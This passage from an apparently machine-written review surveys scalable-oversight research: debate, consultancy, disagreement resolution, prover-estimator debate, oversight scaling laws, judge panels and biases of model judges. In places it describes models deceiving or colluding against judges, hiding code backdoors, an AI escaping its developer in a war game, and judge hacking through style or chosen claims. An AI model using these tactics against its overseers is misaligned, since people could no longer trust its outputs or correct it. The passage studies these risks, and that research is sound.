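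They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had gotten wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In the hidden-story experiment, the honest debaters had often failed to present the right evidence. Here the judge had the information it needed but couldn't use it, so better debaters might not have helped. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy somewhat on the hidden articles but made little difference on the other text questions.

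Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict didn't help either, and sometimes lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also think that current models have more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so training a model to judge might help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people may already be better at judging debates.

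### When the model picks its side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. The model chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

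Suppose the model picks the right answer to 84 of 100 questions. If the judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, it correctly accepts 75.6 right answers and correctly rejects 1.6 wrong ones on average, for an accuracy of about 77%, and it accepts about 14 wrong answers. If a debate leads it to accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 67.2% + 8%, or about 75%, and it accepts 8 wrong answers. Debate makes the judge slightly less accurate but nearly halves the number of wrong answers that training would reward.

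Results on overall accuracy were mixed. Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on hidden articles. On the other tasks, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions with assigned sides, keeping those in which the assignment matched the model's own choice. The opposing debater had to attack the protagonist's answer even when it was right, which probably explains some of the false rejections. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose, as Elasky and colleagues later did with their critic.

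### Working toward agreement instead

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop the requirement that the two models oppose each other to the end. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models and kept the questions on which exactly one of the two was right. In a debate, each model had to keep defending its answer. In disagreement resolution, they instead did the following for up to five turns:

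1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they disagree.
2. It states how confident it is, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's.
3. If they now agree, the discussion ends.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini or the small open model Gemma-3-4B, then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
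|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unaided | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments, no discussion | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of debate's apparent 30-point boost to the judges' accuracy comes from narrowing the choice to two answers. One of the two is always right, so a judge who flipped a coin would score 50%. On average, the debates didn't help these judges tell which model was right.

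Disagreement resolution did better, but the judges contributed very little to it. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 of them. Let *P* be the share of questions on which both models end up with the right answer, *D* the share on which they still disagree, and *q* the judge's chance of picking the right one of two opposing models. Then, roughly:

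- accuracy with disagreement resolution = *P* + *qD*
- accuracy with debate = *q*

Since *D* is tiny, disagreement resolution is more accurate than debate when the models persuade each other of the correct answer more often than the judge can pick the right debater. This becomes less likely as the judge improves. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for two stronger groups.

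A judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer is deferring to the models. On average, always taking the better model's answer would have worked slightly better, although the second pair did improve on its better model. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are honest. If one only pretends to change its mind, or if both make the same mistake, the judge sees two strong models agree on a wrong answer and hears no argument against it.

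### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with better judges, a debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the opponent knows it contains a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

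They give an example with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides all the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again, and so on. After five rounds, the chance that Bob's range contains the factor is one in 100,000. In the end, the judge checks a single number, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for Alice.

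In the earlier game of counting primes, Bob could always point to the wrong half because the theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. The judge also can't rule against Alice just because Bob insists there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean explaining how every piece of the code works. This requirement prevents obfuscation, but the debaters can no longer go straight to the point in dispute, which is the main advantage of debate.

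### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small first reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favors her answer.
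2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it by an agreed rule, such as "true if most of them are true."
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces a set of answers, and the rule turns these into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the current claim. If Bob had given the claim a probability of *p* and Alice called this too low, she earns the result minus *p*. If she called it too high, she earns *p* minus the result.
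5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, a person's ruling on one small claim replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses. The amounts at stake grow from round to round.

Bob can now defeat the argument about the large number. He gives "it is prime" a probability of 0, so Alice gets no first reward. He gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true, because one must be false and he can't tell which. If she picks a range that has no factor, Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. When she divides that range into ten, he gives each part a 99% chance of having no factor, and his error falls to one point. By the time a person rules on a single number, Bob's estimate is almost exactly right and Alice earns very little.

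If Alice's argument is correct and Bob dishonestly gives it a low probability, she needs a way to expose him. The main assumption, stability, makes this possible. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a *ρ*ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. So if Bob's estimate for the conclusion is off by 0.2, *ρ* is 4, and his estimates are consistent with one another, at least one subclaim's estimate must be off by 0.05 or more, and Alice picks that subclaim. His error may shrink by a factor of *ρ* each round, so the stakes grow by the same factor to compensate. If his estimates aren't consistent, she can earn a reward from the inconsistency.

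Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, as in Alice's argument about the ten ranges, a single error makes it false. If we don't know which subclaim is wrong, each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so *ρ* is 10.

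The guarantee has several other conditions:

- Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims and be able to find a stable way to break down the question. If she can't, she tends to lose even when she is right. The method errs toward false rejection.
- The person's final ruling has to be correct.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. That is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so each step has to be small.
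- Bob's success is an average over many questions, and his strategy depends on Alice's. A developer would have to train him against her.

An honest Alice is also guaranteed only a small reward, 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for a debate of depth *d*, or 1/4,096 if *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5. A training algorithm might have trouble detecting such a small difference among noisy rewards. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, but the July 2026 revision fixes this.

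### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which ones are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them (*ρ* is above an agreed limit), she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that, until a person rules on one small claim at the end.

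For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a method, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even without knowing which ones are false, Bob can pick one at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false one. If she had named exactly 50, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and his chance might be only one in 50. The sensitivity rule forbids such an argument.

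For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, *ρ*. If he picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false one at least 1/*ρ* of the time. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is about 3.9.

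Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would be enough to catch it 95% of the time. Each repetition needs one ruling from a person, while checking everything would take 99³ rulings, or nearly a million.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this works for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. But it still assumes the person never makes a mistake. If the person got 1% of the rulings wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 190 repetitions about 85% of the time. The developer would have to tolerate a few losses, and would then need many more repetitions to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

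Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that learns about people's judgments only by asking for rulings can do much better. This limit applies to every claim, not only the hardest ones. If the best way of breaking a claim down has a sensitivity of *ρ* at every step, settling that claim takes a number of rulings proportional to *ρ*^*d*. When every step of an argument is essential, *ρ* is as large as the number of subclaims in each step, so the debate saves almost no rulings compared with checking every subclaim.

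A proof that the booking program always accepts as many requests as possible would probably be of this kind. The manager could settle for a weaker claim, such as that the program finds the best plan for at least 90% of 1,000 past lists of requests. Suppose Alice says it finds the best plan for 990 of them. If the 90% claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 91 of those 990, and Bob has about a one in eleven chance of finding an error by picking one of them at random.

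## Choosing who judges: people, models and panels

Both debate methods assume that a person rules correctly on the last small claim. Real judges make mistakes, so a developer has to decide how capable the judge should be, whether to use people or models, and whether one judge is enough.

### How much weaker the judge can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict the chance of successful oversight from the general ability of the two sides. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch, contain or see through a model working against it. Each model got one Elo rating as the overseer and another as the opponent. By the usual Elo formula, an overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

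These ratings apply to a single game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. If that line is steeper for the opposing side than for the overseer, oversight gets harder even when both sides improve equally in general ability.

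Debate did well by this measure. The judge was the overseer, and the debaters were the opposing side. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, presumably because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. On the fourth set, neither rating changed much with ability. In another game, one model hid a backdoor (a secret harmful behavior) in a program and the overseer reviewed the code. The model hiding the backdoor gained more from general ability than the reviewer did, but this was because stronger models produced a working backdoor more often, not because they were better at fooling the reviewer.

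A developer can also try to cross a large gap in ability in several steps, with a trusted weak model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides have the same general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point to either side's rating. Overseeing a model that is 400 points more capable then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time and all four succeed 52% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

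Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (villagers look for a hidden killer) | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| War game (an AI tries to escape from its developer) | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who flips a coin wins 50% of debates. Debate's large apparent lead over the other games is misleading because an overseer who plays those at random almost never wins.

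The games also leave out much of what makes oversight difficult. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to, and assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, though more advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. The debate ratings come from only 20 questions from each set, and the estimates for several steps assume that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. The formula is useful for thinking about gaps in ability but is a poor guide to any particular judge's accuracy.

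A weaker judge may also need a longer exchange. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it would have to rely more on the models' arguments. Letting the proposer reply to the critique brought the trained model's accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved with the critique alone. Such rebuttals added almost nothing when Elasky and colleagues used verdicts as labels, so they may be worth including mainly when the judge is weak and its verdicts serve as a reward.

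### What debate did for people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the most direct comparison of people and models. Its human experiments gathered 507 judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. A session went like this:

1. The participant chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist.
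2. The participant chose between two narrower statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.
3. The participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy that had orders to defend one of the statements.
4. The participant chose between the narrower statements again.

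The researchers included roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs to see whether debate corrected false beliefs and whether it also led people to abandon true ones.

| | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Assigned consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

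The improvement with debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and the change with consultancy is not. This doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy, because one result can be significant and another insignificant even when the two hardly differ. The paper reports no direct test comparing debate with consultancy for human judges. Based on the counts in the table, *p* is about 0.3 for the difference in final accuracy, so that difference could easily be chance. For the difference in how much people improved, *p* is about 0.04, before any correction for multiple tests.

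The debate group began below 50%, so people would also have improved by guessing the second time. But guessing would have lost them about half of their 38 right answers, and they lost only four. In consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (44% and 41%), as one would expect if they were following a consultant whose side was random. Debate therefore probably did help people tell the statements apart, although 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

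Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but the difference wasn't significant.

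### A larger test on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has stronger evidence on the direct comparison between debate and consultancy. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, completed 448 sessions of each. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources in both roles. Final accuracy was about 70% with debate, 10 points higher than with assigned consultancy, a significant difference (*p* < 0.01). Each person judged several claims, though, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 896 independent judgments would be.

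The results also show how consultancy fails. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive, but most judges had started out right, so more of them could be misled than corrected.

Confidence followed the same pattern. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

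Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics. Only the first advantage is statistically significant, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13).

### What debate did for models

The model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read debates on the same statements:

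| Judge | Unaided | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

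Although the paper's title is about improvement, seven of the eight models were still more accurate after a debate than the people, who scored 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash would be the best choice for a developer who only needed labels for these statements. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, which left little for a debate to add. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study gained so much from debates about a story it hadn't read. People were still more accurate than the model in every format of that study.

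Much of the small models' loss came from a tendency to pick whichever side argued first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

The researchers also tried to make the models resemble the human participants by telling them to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their average starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but did little for the other three large models. A model may keep defending a belief because it was told to hold it, so it imitates a mistaken person imperfectly.

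The results for model judges were more favorable in the COVID-19 study. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when told to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. But the study compared debate with consultancy, not with the models' unaided answers, and GPT-4o was judging copies of itself.

### Models as substitutes for people

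Using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, saves a lot of time. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, so 10,000 human verdicts would take more than 1,800 hours, and training can easily require more.

A model with the same accuracy as people may still make different mistakes. GPT-4o reached the same verdict as the participants 67.9% of the time after reading the same COVID-19 debates, but only 52.2% of the time after consultancies, which is about what coin flips would produce. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of two-choice questions even if their errors were unrelated. A result from model judges therefore needs to be checked with people before anyone relies on it for human oversight.

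### When a majority vote helps

If a single judge isn't accurate enough, a developer can ask several and take the majority verdict. For three independent judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

When judges err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a panel of three is right 65% of the time and a panel of seven 71%. With judges who are right only 45% of the time, the same panels are right 43% and 39% of the time.

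A panel also needs its judges' errors to be independent. Suppose the office manager asks two colleagues to review the booking program, and all three try a few ordinary requests and look for overlaps. They will all approve the program for the same reason. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, the panel is also right 60% of the time. Adding a programmer who tests unusual requests would help more than adding ten colleagues who check the way the manager does.

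Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which are misleading, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of three such judges raises accuracy to 97% on the easy half but lowers it to 22% on the misleading half. The panel therefore approves more misleading answers than a single judge would, even though its average accuracy is almost the same, at 59%.

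*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiments were over. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%. Both improvements are significant, but they come mostly from the debate. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these groups were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so voting added roughly four points, which is close to what the formula predicts for independent judges. Weighting the votes added two more correct groups out of 72.

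Weighting judgments by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. This seemed to hold for people. In a pool of judgments they made after debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Model judges with an instilled false belief, by contrast, were less confident when they were right.

### Discussion and forced agreement

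Judges can also talk before they decide. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion, accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person chatted with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose again.

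The researchers ran similar discussions among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some a true belief and others a false one. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. But pressure to conform also contributed. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% when it didn't, while those in the majority changed theirs 5% and 8% of the time, respectively.

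Panels of different models did better than panels of Claude copies. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels' instructions also gave the judges varied personal backgrounds, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the different models or the different backgrounds helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any format.

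Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, also found that discussion made small models less accurate at deciding whether a solution was correct, in every configuration they tried. Their judges could see the reference answer, so the task was closer to grading with an answer key than to overseeing a stronger model.

### Errors that model judges share

In the same tests, a majority vote of three judges scored only 0.06 points higher than the best single judge, which scored 89.55%. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, so these judges must have made nearly all of their mistakes on the same solutions.

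Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often quite different kinds of judges shared errors. They compared Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with three companies' language models, which write out an explanation. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against checklists or rating scales. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%.

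Rao and Callison-Burch note that some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the human raters, who can follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention. But a panel that shares a misunderstanding of the criteria still can't correct it by voting. Sending uncertain cases to a second judge also helped little, improving on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points even with the best possible threshold for choosing those cases.

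Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, and this problem may grow as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across companies. Before paying for a panel, a developer should test its members on answers already known to be right or wrong and measure how often they misjudge the same ones.

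### A panel facing an opponent

Errors that judges share matter more when a model is looking for them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts this argument from Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). If judges err consistently, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate toward a claim that they get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, but expect larger juries not to help if the jurors share a bias. The results with copies of Claude fit that prediction.

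Suppose three judges are each consistently wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are unrelated. A majority would be wrong about only 2.8% of claims, nearly three-quarters fewer than a single judge. But a debater that can choose among 100 unrelated claims still has a 94% chance of finding at least one that fools the majority. Debaters in the experiments on voting and discussion had to defend fixed statements, so those results measure a panel's average performance, not its performance against a debater that can choose which claims to argue.

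## How presentation moves a judge toward a wrong answer

A debater that can't find a claim the judges get wrong may still win by changing how it presents its argument. For example, the defender of the booking program could restate its argument in formal technical language. This would give the manager no new reason to accept the program, but the manager might find the argument more convincing.

### Testing style apart from evidence

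To find out whether style alone sways a judge, an experimenter has to keep the evidence the same while the style changes:

1. Write a debate about a question with a known answer, and fix the facts that each side may use.
2. Rewrite one side's speeches in the style under test, and leave the other side's speeches alone.
3. Make a second version in which the other side gets the new style instead.
4. Give each judge one version at random.
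5. Compare how often judges choose a side when it has the new style and when its opponent does.

For two sides A and B, the effect of the style is:

shift = ½ × [P(A chosen, A altered) − P(A chosen, B altered)]

If judges choose A 60% of the time when A has the new style and 40% when B has it, the shift is 10 points. The formula halves the 20-point difference because switching versions both removes the style from A and adds it to B.

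A test of how a style affects a judge has to give that style to the right side as often as to the wrong one. If only the wrong answers are long, a judge who simply dislikes long answers will look accurate. The test also has to measure how much the style shifts the judge's verdicts, because average accuracy can miss this effect. A style that helps the right and wrong sides equally decides some cases but leaves average accuracy unchanged.

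### Detective stories with altered arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran a test like this on debates between language models. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side recounted some facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. The opening speeches were the same in every version. The researchers altered one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

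- anchoring: the side keeps returning to the facts it presented first, so that they frame the rest of the case
- fallacies: the side relies on a flawed kind of reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones
- jargon: the side describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms
- length: the side uses more words and adds a second supporting reason

Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, because there were four changes, each with two versions for each side. This made 68 debates in total. The researchers excluded 31 people who had read too fast or failed a question about the story, which left 369 in the analysis. Each person read one debate, chose a side and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the right one.

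Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's speeches were altered and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's were. The shift toward the altered side was half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

| Change | Shift toward the altered side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
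| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single change had a significant effect, and only 72 to 76 people judged each one, too few to rank the changes by effect. Lengthening the speeches also changed their content, adding an extra reason and more facts from the story, which a sensible judge might take into account. Leaving out length, the other three shifts average about 7.8 points, which would probably still be distinguishable from zero, judging by the reported standard errors.

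The reported counts imply that 51.4% of people chose the right side in the unaltered debates and 51.5% in the altered ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the changes had no effect. Both figures are also close to chance, and style may matter less when a judge finds the case clear.

Judges of the unaltered debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Altering the first speaker's speeches apparently didn't raise that share, and all of the change in judges' choices came from altering the second speaker's. This is a little puzzling but could be chance, since only 72 people judged unaltered debates. Still, it leaves some doubt about whether the changes help both speakers equally.

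Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one order, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier.

After giving their verdicts, people said which side, if any, had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read an altered debate, 30% named the altered side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others who read an altered debate. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to choose that side, or they may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate than the others. People who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

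### How the debates were chosen

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers gave the altered debates to six language models and compared their verdicts with those on the unaltered versions. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. In the most extreme case, five of the six models named the right culprit in the unaltered debate, but none did after the researchers added jargon to the wrong side's speeches.

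The 8.6-point shift therefore overstates how much these styles would sway people in ordinary debates. Suppose half of all jargon-filled speeches move people by 9 points and the other half don't move them at all. If the filter kept only the first kind, the experiment would find a shift of 9 points, even though the average for all jargon-filled speeches is 4.5. The real filter was probably much less precise, because it used models to predict what would sway people, and a model can also change its verdict by chance.

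However, some selection is realistic for a debater trained to win. Training reinforces whatever works on the actual judge, over many more attempts, so the shift could be larger than 8.6 points. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues instructed their debaters to use these styles and did no training, so their results don't show whether a model would discover the styles by itself.

### What sways model judges

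Sensitivity to the order of the answers used to be the best-known bias of model judges, but it has nearly disappeared from recent language models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model may change its verdict when it gets the same prompt again, so they subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the two older judges, but at most 6 by any of the newer ones. They also tested eight decision models, which like Jev return only probabilities. All eight still had the bias, although every prompt told them to ignore the order.

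The effect of length depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which the longer one added words but no new facts. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also penalized padding. By contrast, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images were more vulnerable to length than to order. A proposer might therefore gain by padding its answers for one judge and trimming them for another.

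Formatting had a stronger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges, and the two effects were about equal on the fifth, Llama. All five favored formatted answers over plain prose with the same content, and their scores ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

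Judges also react to claims about who wrote an answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), model judges most favored answers labeled as an expert's, followed by those labeled as an ordinary person's, a language model's, and an unknown author's, in that order. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels, so a developer who read the justifications would not have discovered the bias.

An invented citation can turn a judge against the answer that includes it. For the typical decision model, Lukassen and colleagues found that adding one to the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. These judges were ruling on the citation instead of the answer, though distrusting a made-up source may be sensible. The benchmark that the researchers adapted had put citations only on worse answers, so a judge with this bias would have seemed good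 at identifying the better answer.

Emotional language had the largest effect on the decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models had a similar weakness. But both answers in each pair were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

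### Confident wording

The evidence on confident wording comes mainly from studies of people. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. Some explanations contained a contradiction or an invented detail, or left out a necessary step. The researchers varied only the words expressing certainty, such as "might" or "definitely."

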